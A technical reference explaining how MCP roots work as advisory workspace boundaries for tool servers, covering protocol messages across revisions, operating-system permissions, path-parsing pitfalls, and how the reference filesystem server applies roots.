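# Roots in the Model Context Protocol as advisory workspace boundaries for tool servers

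## What a tool server can reach before any root is declared

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for an AI application, such as a chat program or a code editor, to connect a language model to other programs that hold data or carry out work. A root is a `file://` address, with an optional display name, that the application declares to one of those programs to mark a directory or file as relevant to the current work. Roots have been part of the protocol since its first revision, dated 5 November 2024. They still work, but the maintainers deprecated them in the revision of 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) advises against adopting them in new software.

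Declaring a root does not change which files the other program is able to open. That depends on where the program runs and on whose account it runs under. (On Unix systems the administrator's account also goes by the name "root". The word here always means the MCP feature.)

### One file, read through a server

Suppose a user opens the folder `/home/user/projects/myproject` in the code editor Visual Studio Code and asks the model in the chat panel what the project does. The model needs the project's README file, but a language model only produces text, so another program has to open the file. Here that program is the MCP project's filesystem server, whose tools read, create, move and search for files.

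In the Model Context Protocol project's architecture overview, the editor is the host, meaning the application the user works in, which runs the model and one or more MCP clients. Each client is the part of the host that holds the connection to one server, a program that offers tools or data to the model through MCP. The host creates a separate client for each server, so if the user also connects the editor to Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, the editor creates a second client for it.

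The file read begins when the client sends the filesystem server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a name, a description and an input format for each of its tools. The host merges the lists from all connected servers into a single registry and shows it to the model, which picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The host intercepts this choice, finds the server that provides the tool, and has the matching client send a `tools/call` request asking the server to run it. The server opens the file and returns its text, which the host adds to the conversation. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", and in this example the model chose which file to read, because the user asked a question about the project without naming a file.

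Leaving out the metadata that every request carries in the 2026-07-28 revision, the call looks roughly like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_text_file",
    "arguments": { "path": "/home/user/projects/myproject/README.md" }
  }
}
```

The path is an ordinary string, and nothing in the message ties it to the folder the user has open. A call with `/home/user/.ssh/id_rsa`, where the user's private key for logging in to other machines is usually stored, would be equally well formed. Whether it succeeds depends on the server's code and the operating system.

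A person may also be able to block access. In the 2025-11-25 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended, but did not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call. Claude Desktop, the example chat program in Model Context Protocol's *Connect to local MCP servers*, asks for the user's approval before each file operation. This is a real check on the model but a weak one on the server, because the user approves only the call, while the server's process can run any code it contains before the call arrives and while carrying it out. If the process opens a second file along the way, no request for that file passes through the client, so the user is never asked to approve it.

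### Local and remote servers

MCP has two standard transports for carrying messages between a client and a server. With stdio (standard input and output), the client launches the server as a subprocess on the same machine. The client writes each message as one line to the server's input stream, reads replies from its output stream, and shuts the server down by closing the input stream (Model Context Protocol, *stdio*, 2026). With Streamable HTTP, the client sends every message as a web request to a single address, and the server can run anywhere. The 2025-11-25 revision had the same two transports (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

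The filesystem server in the example is local. Claude Desktop and Visual Studio Code both start it on the user's machine. The official Sentry server is remote. It runs on Sentry's platform and typically serves many clients at once.

The transport is a good guide to whether a server is local or remote, but it does not define the difference. A server can run on the user's machine and still listen for HTTP requests, and Model Context Protocol (2025) counts such a server as local in its security guidance. File access depends on which machine the process runs on.

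A remote server cannot open the user's files. A program opens files through the operating system it runs on, so if a server on Sentry's platform tried to open `/home/user/projects/myproject/README.md`, it would look on Sentry's disk. Its only information about the user's machine is what the client sends. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) allows only requests and notifications from the client, and responses and notifications from the server, in the 2026-07-28 revision. A server may answer a call by requesting further input, mainly an answer from the user, a completion from the host's model, or the list of roots. None of these is a request to read a file. A root declared to a remote server therefore gives it only the name of a location it cannot read.

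File contents can still reach a remote server that opens no files itself. The model might read a document through the local filesystem server and then include the text in the arguments of a call to the remote server, and the host would deliver that call like any other.

### Whose permissions a local server has

On Linux, every process has a user ID and one or more group IDs, and the kernel checks them against a file's permissions whenever the process tries to open the file. According to *credentials(7)* in the Linux man-pages, a child process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, and it ordinarily keeps them when it loads a different program. So when a user logs in and starts an editor, and the editor launches the filesystem server, the server runs as that user. The operating system does not take into account which folder the user has open in the editor.

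Windows and macOS work to the same effect. The maintainers' guide to local servers gives a configuration for each, and with both comes the warning that the server runs with the permissions of the user's account and can perform any file operation that the user could perform by hand. The macOS version has Claude Desktop start the server with this command:

```
npx -y @modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem /Users/username/Desktop /Users/username/Downloads
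```

The guide describes the two paths at the end as the directories that the server can access. This is consistent with the warning because only the server's own code enforces the limit. The filesystem server receives the paths as command-line arguments when it starts and refuses requests for paths elsewhere. The operating system does not restrict access based on these arguments, so another program started with them could ignore them and open the Documents folder.

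A server running under an ordinary user account cannot read another user's private files or change system files that only an administrator may change. Within that account, though, it can generally reach every project on the machine, the keys and passwords that other programs have stored under the user's name, and years of documents. The security guidance gives an example of a hostile startup command that could install a package and then post the user's `id_rsa` key to an outside website. It also lists bugs in legitimate servers as a possible cause of irreversible data loss.

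The maintainers say that a client offering one-click installation of local servers MUST show the user the exact command and get explicit approval before running it. They only recommend, with a SHOULD, that the client also start the server in a sandbox with restrictions imposed by the operating system. Unless a user has checked, it is safest to assume that a local server runs with the full access of the user's account.

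### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protecting stored information. One of them, the principle of least privilege, became the standard test for this kind of problem. It holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone investigates the misuse of a privilege.

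The filesystem server in the example falls far short of that standard. Its job was to read one README file. Even allowing for later questions about other files in the project, it needs only read access to the project folder, but the process can read and write nearly everything the user owns. Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, holds that a program should start with no access and gain it by explicit permission, whereas a local server starts with nearly all of the user's access.

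The same is true of almost any program that a user starts on a desktop computer, including the editor itself. But in an ordinary editor the user chooses which file to open, while with a tool server the model picks the path, based partly on text it has just read, which someone other than the user may have written. Excess access is therefore more likely to be used in a tool server than in an editor.

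### Advisory and enforced boundaries

An advisory or an enforced boundary can limit the excess access. An advisory boundary works only if the program follows it, while an enforced boundary is imposed from outside the program and holds whether or not the program complies.

File locks on Linux are a common example of an advisory mechanism. Suppose two programs append to the same log file. Each calls the system function `flock()` to take an exclusive lock before it writes, so the second waits until the first has finished and their lines don't get mixed up. A third program that never calls `flock()` can still write to the file while one of them holds the lock. According to the Linux man page *flock(2)*, the locks are advisory only, and a process with suitable permissions on the file "is free to ignore" them. They work well between programs that follow the convention, but they weren't designed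 to stop a program that doesn't.

The same function, `flock()`, can also produce an enforced boundary. SMB is a network file-sharing protocol common on Windows. Since version 5.5, the Linux kernel has translated a `flock()` lock on a file in an SMB share into a mandatory SMB lock. Another program that tries to read or write the locked file gets a permission error, whether or not it uses locks itself, though the exact behaviour can vary with the protocol version, mount options and file server. The code of the program that takes the lock is unchanged, but something outside the intruding program now refuses access.

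Whether a boundary is advisory or enforced therefore depends on which program it applies to. The two directories on the filesystem server's command line are advisory for the server, because only its own code gives them any effect. They are closer to enforced for the model, which cannot open a path the server refuses if it has no other way to open files. People who disagree over whether such a list "restricts access" may be thinking of different programs.

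Saltzer and Schroeder excluded features that serve only to prevent mistakes from their definition of protection. They granted that such features may give enough control that any breach is probably deliberate, but thought it wrong to claim that a system with nothing else provided security. Roots raise the same question, and the maintainers' description of them has changed. The 2024-11-05 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Roots* stated that roots "define the boundaries of where servers can operate", but specified only that servers SHOULD respect them. The 2026-07-28 revision calls roots "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism". In both revisions, the server decides whether to check each path.

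A local tool server can already open whatever the user can, so the rest of this reference examines what declaring a root limits in practice. The answer may depend on whether the server is careful, faulty or hostile. It also affects how much protection an operating-system sandbox must provide, and how useful either kind of boundary is once the model has many other tools.

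## How a client declares roots and a server learns of changes

A server can take account of the user's workspace, the folder or folders open in the host, only if the client sends it that information. In revisions through 25 November 2025, the server requests the list of roots whenever it needs it, and the client sends a short notification when the list changes. The 28 July 2026 revision moved the request inside the tool call and dropped the notification. Both forms are still in use because older software follows the older revision.

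Messages in both forms follow JSON-RPC, a convention for calls between programs. A request has an `id`, which the reply repeats so the sender can match the two. A notification has no `id` and gets no reply.

### The exchange up to revision 2025-11-25

A client opens the connection with an `initialize` request, in which it lists its capabilities, the optional protocol features that it supports. A client that supports roots MUST include them:

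```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "initialize",
  "params": {
    "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25",
    "capabilities": { "roots": { "listChanged": true } },
    "clientInfo": { "name": "example-editor", "version": "1.0" }
  }
}
```

The `roots` entry means that the server may request the list. If `listChanged` is true, the client also promises to notify the server whenever the list changes. A client can support roots without making that promise, in which case the server isn't notified of later changes.

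The declaration names no directories. To get them, the server sends a request of its own:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "roots/list" }
```

The client answers with an array of roots:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "roots": [
      {
        "uri": "file:///home/user/repos/frontend",
        "name": "Shop frontend"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The `uri` field MUST be a `file://` address, and the `name` field is optional. The format has no standard field for access rights or exclusions, so a client can't mark a root as read-only or exclude a subfolder from it. If a user keeps financial records inside a project folder, the client can either declare the whole project or declare each of the other subfolders as a separate root.

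A client that doesn't support roots should answer `roots/list` with the standard error -32601, "Method not found", and a server should check for the capability before it sends the request. The Model Context Protocol's Ruby library raises an error in the server's code if the capability is missing.

The host's developers decide how it chooses roots. The Model Context Protocol suggests a workspace picker, perhaps combined with automatic detection from version control. According to its guide to client features, most hosts automatically declare a folder as a root when the user opens it, though some also let advanced users configure the list by hand. The roots can therefore include folders outside the workspace or leave out folders within it.

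### Adding one repository and closing another

Suppose the user has only `/home/user/repos/frontend` open, and the server has received the list above and stored it. The user now adds `/home/user/repos/backend` to the same editor window. Because the client declared `listChanged`, it MUST send this:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "notifications/roots/list_changed" }
```

That is the whole message. It doesn't contain the new list or name the folder that changed. The server has to send `roots/list` again, this time with `id` 2, and the client's reply now has two entries:

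```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "roots": [
      {
        "uri": "file:///home/user/repos/frontend",
        "name": "Shop frontend"
      },
      {
        "uri": "file:///home/user/repos/backend",
        "name": "Shop backend"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Later the user closes the frontend repository. The client sends the same notification as before, which doesn't indicate whether a folder was added or removed. The server sends a third `roots/list` request, which returns only the backend repository, and detects the removal by comparing the new list with the one it stored.

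*Support for MCP client features*, the Model Context Protocol's documentation for its Go library, also advises developers to have the server read the list back, because the notification indicates only that something changed. Since every reply contains the complete list, the server can miss an intermediate version and still end up with the right one. For example, if the user adds the backend and closes the frontend within a second, the server may send one request after both changes and never see the list with two entries.

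### The interval before the server has the new list

After the user changes the roots, the server works from the old list until the client replies. For a local server, this delay should usually last a fraction of a second.

Just after the user adds the backend, a server that follows roots might leave it out of a search or refuse to open a file in it. The user will probably notice and try again. Just after the user closes the frontend, the server might still edit files there, though the user believes the folder is out of scope. That error is more serious and harder to notice.

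The 2025-11-25 revision sets no limit on this interval. Servers SHOULD "handle root list changes gracefully", but the revision doesn't define graceful handling. The client gets no confirmation. It can see a new `roots/list` request arrive, and a cautious host could hold back tool calls until the client has answered one, but the protocol doesn't require that. The notification also doesn't cancel a tool call in progress. If the server is halfway through renaming a function in both repositories when the user closes one of them, it may well finish the rename in both.

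Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request* (February 2026) states that a server must send `roots/list` only while handling a client's request, such as a tool call. A `list_changed` notification isn't a request, so an idle server that receives one apparently has to wait for the next tool call before it can fetch the new list.

The message diagram on the 2025-11-25 *Roots* page and the example for the Go library seem to conflict with this rule, because both show the server sending `roots/list` straight after the notification, without a tool call. The working group behind the rule reported that, in a scan of GitHub, every implementation but one already complied. That is surprising given the diagram, but the scan may have focused on two related features, sampling (a server's request for a completion from the host's model) and elicitation (its request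 for an answer from the user). The Ruby library follows the stricter reading. Its documentation warns developers against requests that aren't tied to a client's request, and its sample notification handler prints a message that tools will see the updated roots on the next call.

Waiting does little harm if the server is written for it. When the notification arrives, the server can mark its stored list as out of date, then request a new one at the start of the next tool call, before touching any file. A server that starts work from the stored list while refreshing it in the background still has to make the request, and may act on outdated roots.

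Even before the rule, a remote server using Streamable HTTP under the 2025-11-25 revision could send a request outside any tool call only over a separate, optional stream that the client had to open. The working group judged that server authors could not rely on that stream.

### The exchange in revision 2026-07-28

The 2026-07-28 revision has no `initialize` request. Hefner and Roth (2025), in *Make MCP Stateless*, proposed removing it because it forced a server to remember each client between requests, which is inconvenient for an operator who runs many copies of a server and wants any copy to answer any request. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities in a field named `_meta`, and a server MUST NOT infer capabilities from earlier requests. Hefner and Roth left the roots themselves out of `_meta` because a long list would add bulk to every request, including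 the many that don't need it.

In the revised protocol, suppose the user again has both repositories open, and the model calls a search tool to find a function. The client sends:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_code",
    "arguments": { "query": "loginUser" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
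      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "roots": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

The server needs to know where to search. It can no longer send the client a separate request, so it ends the call with an interim result, which the specification names `InputRequiredResult`:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "workspace": { "method": "roots/list" }
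    },
    "requestState": "text that only the server interprets"
  }
}
```

The client gathers the roots and makes the same call again, with a new `id` and the answer attached:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_code",
    "arguments": { "query": "loginUser" },
    "inputResponses": {
      "workspace": {
        "roots": [
          { "uri": "file:///home/user/repos/frontend" },
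          { "uri": "file:///home/user/repos/backend" }
        ]
      }
    },
    "requestState": "text that only the server interprets",
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "roots": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

The server now runs the search and returns an ordinary result. The server chose the label `workspace`, and the client repeats it so that the server can match the answer to the question. `requestState` lets the server have the client store notes about the unfinished call, so that a different copy of the server can handle the retry. Roth and McCaffrey (2026) proposed the pattern in *Multi Round-Trip Requests* because the copies would otherwise need shared storage, or a load balancer that always sends a given client to the same copy.

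*Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) sets the rules for this exchange. A server may return an `InputRequiredResult` only in reply to a tool call, a request to read a resource (data the server offers) or a request for a prompt template. It can't return one in reply to `tools/list`, so it can't tailor its list of tools to the user's roots in that way. It MUST NOT request roots from a client that hasn't declared the roots capability on that same request. If it can't do the work without roots, it has to return an error naming the missing capability.

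The client MUST send back `requestState` unchanged and without interpreting it. Servers must treat the returned value as if an attacker had written it, and must protect it against tampering if it affects what the caller may do. This protection doesn't cover the roots, because they come from the client and the server has no independent way to check them against the folders the user has open.

The new form adds a round trip, so a call that would otherwise need two messages takes four. Developers may not notice, since the Go library's client fetches the roots and retries the call by default. Error handling is simpler than before. The server doesn't wait for anything after sending its interim result, so a client that fails to gather the roots doesn't have to report the failure, and the server must not assume that the client will retry.

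### What happened to the change notification

The 2026-07-28 *Roots* page shows the roots capability as an empty object with no `listChanged` flag, and includes no change notification. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the changelog for the revision, confirms that the maintainers removed `notifications/roots/list_changed` as part of making the protocol stateless. The revision added a `subscriptions/listen` request for change notifications, but these go from server to client and cover tools, prompts and resources. The revision has no equivalent for roots.

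The removal conflicts with the maintainers' commitments elsewhere. Van Gent (2026) promised in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, the proposal that deprecated roots in the same revision, that messages between clients and servers would stay the same during the deprecation period and that no message types would be removed. The proposal lists the roots notification among the types to keep. The changelog also describes the deprecated features as "fully functional". That is true of `roots/list`, in its new wrapping, but a server that supports only the new revision is no longer notified of changes.

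This most affects servers that cache roots. The 2026-07-28 page still recommends that servers "cache root information appropriately" but no longer recommends that they handle list changes. If a server fetches the list on the first tool call and waits for a notification before fetching it again, under the new revision it will keep that first list for as long as its process runs. When the user closes the frontend repository, the server will still treat it as part of the workspace, and no error will appear on either side.

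The new revision gives such a server little else to work with. Results such as the list of tools now include a `ttlMs` field, a hint in milliseconds about how long a copy stays fresh, but the list of roots has no such field. The maintainers also removed sessions, which a remote server could have used to keep one client's roots apart from another's. Even then, sessions were an unreliable guide. According to the proposal to remove them, some clients started a new session for each tool call and others for each launch of the application, so a server couldn't predict how long one would last. But a local server launched over stdio can keep its client's roots in memory, because a single client starts its process.

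The safest approach is to request the roots in every call that uses them and discard them when the call ends. *Multi Round-Trip Requests (MRTR)*, from the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's C# library, includes a tool that needs an updated list of roots among the uses of the pattern. The new exchange then gives a fresher list than the old one, because the list arrives with the call that depends on it and can go out of date only while that call is running. A server that can't make the extra round trip on every call could store the list for a short fixed time, but the list could then be wrong for up to that long.

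### Who is obliged to do what

In the specification, MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may depart from for a good reason. The duties changed little between the first revision and the latest:

| Who | Duty | Strength | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Declare the roots capability | MUST | At connection up to 2025-11-25; on each request in 2026-07-28 |
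| Client | Send a notification when roots change, if it declared `listChanged` | MUST | Up to 2025-11-25 |
| Client | Expose only roots with appropriate permissions; validate their addresses; implement access controls; monitor whether roots remain accessible | MUST | All |
| Client | Ask the user's consent before exposing roots; provide a clear interface for managing them | SHOULD | All |
| Server | Respect root boundaries; validate all paths against the roots; cope when a root becomes unavailable | SHOULD | All |
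| Server | Handle changes to the list gracefully | SHOULD | Up to 2025-11-25 |
| Server | Request roots only from a client that has declared the capability | SHOULD, then MUST | MUST from 2026-07-28 |

Every duty about the server's use of files is a SHOULD. The client's stricter duties mostly concern the quality of the list. For example, validating addresses guards against path traversal, in which a path uses `..` segments to leave its apparent folder. The address `file:///home/user/repos/frontend/../..` appears to point to the frontend repository but resolves to `/home/user`. The specification doesn't define the duty to "implement proper access controls". A client can't see which files a server opens, so this duty presumably covers the client's own handling of roots and tool calls.

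Asking for consent is only a SHOULD, so a host that declares each folder without asking breaks no absolute rule. Root addresses can be sensitive, since a path often contains the user's name and the names of projects or customers. Van Gent considered this exposure of the user's filesystem a security drawback of roots.

According to the guide to client features, the specification says that servers SHOULD respect roots, not that they MUST enforce them, "because servers run code the client cannot control". That explains why a client shouldn't rely on servers to respect roots, but it doesn't quite explain why the specification stops at SHOULD. It imposes other absolute duties that a client can't check, such as protecting `requestState` from tampering. A MUST would at least have made a server that ignored roots non-compliant. It would also have required every server that opens files to handle roots,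 which would have been a lot to ask for a feature that many clients never supported.

### From "boundaries" to "informational guidance"

The revisions of November 2024, June 2025 and November 2025 all introduce roots with the same sentence, which states that roots define the boundaries of where servers can operate, "allowing them to understand which directories and files they have access to". The quoted part is wrong if read literally, because a root doesn't change which files a server can open.

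The 2026-07-28 text replaces this with a description of roots as the directories and files that "the client considers relevant". It adds that roots are informational guidance and that the protocol does not force servers to stay within them. Servers should still respect root boundaries and validate paths, but the maintainers withdrew the suggestion that roots control access.

The new wording dates from between the revisions of 25 November 2025 and 28 July 2026, probably from before mid-April 2026. Van Gent's proposal, created on 14 April 2026, already quotes "informational guidance" as the specification's description of roots, though the proposal's text could have changed before its adoption.

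The changelog neither lists nor explains the change of wording. The maintainers most likely changed the specification to match the guide to client features. The guide describes roots as a way for clients and servers to coordinate, "not a security boundary", and recommends file permissions and sandboxing for actual security. It still mentions change notifications, so it was evidently written for the older protocol. The Ruby library's documentation still uses the old description, introducing roots as the boundaries of where a server can operate, a few lines above a notice that the feature is deprecated.

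### Faults in `file://` addresses

Before it can use a root, a server has to turn the address into a path that its operating system understands. The *Roots* pages require the `file://` form but give no rules for encoding special characters or for Windows drives. A common shortcut is to delete the first seven characters, `file://`, and treat the rest as a path. This works for `file:///home/user/repos/frontend` and fails for many other folders:

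| Folder | Correct address | Result of deleting `file://` |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/user/My Project` | `file:///home/user/My%20Project` | `/home/user/My%20Project` |
| `C:\Users\ana\project` | `file:///C:/Users/ana/project` | `/C:/Users/ana/project` |
| `/home/user/work/#old` | `file:///home/user/work/%23old` | `/home/user/work/%23old` |

An address can't contain a literal space, so the client writes `%20`, and the server has to convert it back. On Windows, the slash before the drive letter is part of the address but not the path. Some programs also write the colon after the drive letter as `%3A`, so a server that looks for `C:` won't find it. A server that handles any of these incorrectly typically looks for a folder that doesn't exist. The standard libraries of most programming languages include a function that does the conversion correctly, such as `fileURLToPath` in Node.js.

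Mistakes on the client's side can be worse. Suppose a client builds the address for the last folder in the table by putting `file://` in front of the path without encoding it, which gives `file:///home/user/work/#old`. The `#` starts a fragment, which isn't part of the path, so a server that parses the address correctly gets `/home/user/work/`. The user opened one subfolder, but the server's root now covers the whole `work` folder.

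The number of slashes in a root's address also matters, because the text between the second and third slash is the name of a machine and is normally left empty. The first example in the Go library's documentation declares the roots `file://a` and `file://b`, in which `a` and `b` are in the machine name's position and the path is empty. The example works because it only prints the addresses, but a developer who copied the pattern would declare roots that point to no folder.

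Even a well-formed address can mean different things to the two programs. If the editor runs on Windows and the server runs in Windows Subsystem for Linux, the editor's `C:\Users\ana\project` is normally `/mnt/c/Users/ana/project` on the server. A server in a container has a similar problem when the project is mounted at a different path. A remote server usually finds nothing at the address. But if its own disk has a folder with the same path, which is quite possible for a generic name such as `/workspace`, it could read or write its own files there while the user believes it is working on the project.

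## How the reference filesystem server turns roots into allowed directories

The filesystem server in the earlier examples checks the paths in tool calls against a list of allowed directories. Declaring a root affects file access only if the server changes that list in response. The MCP maintainers publish the server as a reference for other developers, and some have copied its handling of roots.

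Anthropic rewrote large parts of the server around mid-2025 to add support for roots, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, a security researcher's report on a flaw in the path check. In the February 2026 source code hosted on Glama, an index of MCP servers, the list of allowed directories can come from the startup arguments or from the client's roots.

### Reading the startup arguments

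The server treats each command-line argument as a directory. It converts each one to an absolute path and follows any symbolic links (files that point to another path) to the real location. It then checks that each path exists and is a directory. If any path fails this check, the server exits before it connects to the client.

The code is inconsistent about missing folders. According to a comment, the server keeps a path it can't resolve so that the operator (the person who writes the startup command) can name a folder that doesn't exist yet. But a few lines later, the server exits because the folder is missing.

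A contributor to the project, nulone (2026), reported that users who had configured an external drive or network share lost access to all their folders when any one path was unavailable. Roots couldn't help, because the server stopped before it could request them. nulone proposed that the server skip unavailable directories with a warning and stop only if none were left. The proposal closed in January 2026, when nulone deleted the repository it came from, but by April the server's source included a similar filter. Skipping a directory can only shorten the list of allowed directories, so it doesn't give the model any extra access.

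If the operator gives no arguments, the server prints a usage message and continues with an empty list of allowed directories, because the client may supply roots.

### Requesting roots and replacing the list

Once the client reports that it has finished connecting, the server checks whether the client declared the roots capability. If so, the server sends `roots/list` and passes the answer to a function that returns the usable directories. Those directories become the whole list. The server repeats these steps whenever the client sends a notification that its roots have changed. In pseudocode, the February 2026 version works like this:

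```
at startup:
    allowed = directories from the command line    # may be empty
    if any of them is missing or not a directory: exit

when the client has finished connecting:
    if the client declared the roots capability:
        update_from_roots()
    else if allowed is empty:
        raise an error

when a roots/list_changed notification arrives:
    update_from_roots()

update_from_roots():
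    send roots/list to the client
    if the request fails:
        write to the log and stop                  # allowed is unchanged
    valid = usable directories among the roots
    if valid is not empty:
        allowed = valid                            # replaces everything
    else:
        write to the log                           # allowed is unchanged
```

The client's roots replace the directories the operator passed at startup. If the operator starts the server with `/home/user/notes` and the client declares `/home/user/repos/frontend`, the server removes the notes folder from its allowed directories and never goes back to the startup arguments while the process runs. To keep the notes folder, the client would have to declare it as a root as well.

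This version also processes tool calls while it waits for the client's answer. Suppose the operator starts the server with `/home/user/repos`, and the client is about to declare only the `frontend` subfolder. If a tool call arrives before the client's answer, the server checks it against the startup list, so the call could edit a file in `backend`.

The `list_allowed_directories` tool returns the current list. A user who is unsure which directories the server will accept can ask the model to call it.

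### What the list contains in each case

The maintainers have since rewritten the server's README and changed some of the behaviour it describes. Vibe Index's *filesystem* reproduces the new README. The table compares the new README with the February 2026 source for clients using protocol revisions up to 2025-11-25.

| Situation | Allowed directories, February 2026 source | Allowed directories, newer README |
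|---|---|---|
| Arguments only; the client doesn't support roots | Startup directories | Startup directories |
| Roots only | The client's roots | The client's roots |
| Both | The client's roots | The client's roots, or their overlap with the startup directories if the operator sets `--confine-roots` |
| Neither; the client doesn't support roots | None; the server raises an error | None; the server logs the reason, closes the connection and exits |
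| No arguments; the client's first list is empty or invalid | None; the server keeps running | None; the server keeps running |
| Arguments; the client's first list is empty or invalid | Startup directories | Startup directories |
| The client declares valid roots, then withdraws them all | The last valid roots | None; the server refuses every path |

The older README, from December 2025, didn't match the source on what happens when the server has no arguments and the client returns an empty list. According to the text in Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, the server would raise an error during initialization if the client didn't support roots "(or provides empty roots)". In the source, the server raises the error only if the client hasn't declared the capability. If the client declares it and then returns an empty list, the server writes one line to the log. The error message also mentions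 empty roots, but the server never raises it for that reason.

The code's behavior here is better than what its documentation describes. A user may well start an editor with no folder open. If the server stopped then, the user would have to restart it after opening a project, whereas a running server can pick up the new folder from the next notification. Until then, however, the server appears connected and offers all its tools but has no directory to use them in. The newer README describes this correctly.

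### Withdrawing the last root

The more serious problem in the February 2026 source appears when a user closes the last open folder. Suppose the client has declared `frontend` and `backend`. When the user closes `backend`, the client notifies the server, which correctly shrinks its list to `frontend`. When the user then closes `frontend`, the client returns an empty list. The server finds no valid directories in it and keeps the old list, so the model can still read and change files in `frontend`.

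So a client could withdraw any root except the last. The user is unlikely to notice, because the server doesn't report to the client what it did with the list. It only logs "No valid root directories provided by client", without noting that the old directories still apply.

An invalid list has the same effect. If the user closes `frontend` and opens a project whose path the server can't resolve, such as a Windows path sent to a server running on Linux, the server keeps `frontend` as an allowed directory and doesn't add the new project. The user will probably notice that the new project doesn't work, but not that the old one is still accessible.

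The fault arises because the server treats an empty first list the same way as an empty list sent after the client has declared roots. In the first case, keeping the startup directories is reasonable, since the operator chose them and the client has offered no alternative. In the second, the user has most likely closed everything. The February 2026 code couldn't distinguish the two cases because it didn't record whether it had ever applied a client's roots.

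The newer README describes a procedure that can. In pseudocode, it amounts to this:

```
update_from_roots():
    make new tool calls wait until this finishes
    valid = usable directories among the client's roots
    if --confine-roots is set and there are startup directories:
        valid = overlap of valid with the startup directories
    if valid is not empty:
        allowed = valid
        roots_in_force = true
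    else if roots_in_force:
        allowed = nothing                          # access revoked
    # otherwise the startup directories stay
```

After a client withdraws every root, the server refuses all paths until the client declares a usable one. A client that sends an empty list by mistake will interrupt the user's work, whereas the older server would have kept using the old folders. That seems the right tradeoff, since the user can see an interruption and fix it.

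Making tool calls wait also removes most of the period in which they could use outdated roots. A call that arrives while the server is fetching the new list can't use a folder the client has just withdrawn. The README doesn't describe what happens to calls that were already running when the notification arrived.

Many users probably ran the older behaviour for months. In mid-June, DepScope's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem*, a page that tracks the package, listed version 2026.1.14, published on 14 January 2026, as the latest, with about 300,000 downloads a week. 0dev's *Model Context Protocol Servers Repository Releases Version 2026.8.31*, an automated notice, records a later release that updated the filesystem package, but it does not list the changes. To check how an installed copy behaves, a user can close every folder in the editor and then ask the model to call `list_allowed_directories`.

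### Whether roots should override the operator's directories

The most contested part of the design is that roots replace the startup directories. An operator who names `/home/user/notes` on the command line would reasonably expect the server to stay inside it. But if the user starts the client in their home folder, and the client declares its working directory as a root, the server's allowed area expands to all of `/home/user`. If the client declares `/home/user/repos/frontend` instead, the model can edit code that the operator never shared and can no longer read the notes.

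GitHub pull request 3970 proposed reversing this order so that command-line directories would take precedence over roots. If the operator had given any usable directories, the server would never request roots and would ignore notifications about them. Roots would apply only when the command line named no directories. According to comments in the code, the change is meant to stop clients from overriding the user's explicit configuration.

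The proposal came with tests that start the server and exchange messages with it. In both tests of the new rule, the simulated client never answers `roots/list`, so the startup directory would have stayed allowed under the old code too. The tests can tell the versions apart only by a log message. This is a minor weakness, because the change is short and its effect is easy to see from the code.

The proposal was still open in late April 2026. The newer README describes a different rule, so the maintainers either declined the proposal or later replaced it. By default, roots still override the startup directories. With the `--confine-roots` option, the server allows only paths inside both a startup directory and a root.

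Suppose the operator has started the server with `/home/user/notes` and `/home/user/repos`. The three rules then give these results:

| Root declared by the client | Roots replace arguments (default) | Arguments win (pull request 3970) | Overlap (`--confine-roots`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/home/user/repos/frontend` | `frontend` | `notes` and `repos` | `frontend` |
| `/home/user` | All of `/home/user` | `notes` and `repos` | `notes` and `repos` |
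| `/home/user/taxes`, as the first root | `taxes` | `notes` and `repos` | `notes` and `repos` |
| `/home/user/taxes`, after a root inside `repos` | `taxes` | `notes` and `repos` | Nothing |

The case for giving roots precedence over startup arguments is that roots follow the user's current work. An operator usually writes the startup arguments once, in a configuration file, and may name a broad folder to avoid editing the file for every project. Roots can narrow access to the current project. They can also change during a session without a restart, which is why the December 2025 README recommended them. The GitHub documentation for docling-mcp, a server for working with documents, makes a similar case. Users choose in the client which folders to share, and the server's access changes to match.

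The reason to let arguments take precedence over roots is that they are usually the more deliberate choice. Someone typed those paths for this particular server, while most hosts declare a folder as a root automatically when the user opens it, and the user may not mean to let a tool server write there. The drawback is that the client can't narrow access. In the example, closing `backend` would have no effect, because all of `repos` would stay on the list.

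A malicious client gains little under either rule. For a local server, the client runs the startup command, so it could pass different arguments or open the files without the server. The model doesn't send the roots either. The dispute is therefore mainly about ordinary clients accidentally replacing a list that the operator chose with care. The dispute matters more if someone other than the user controls the command line, such as an administrator who supplies a fixed startup script.

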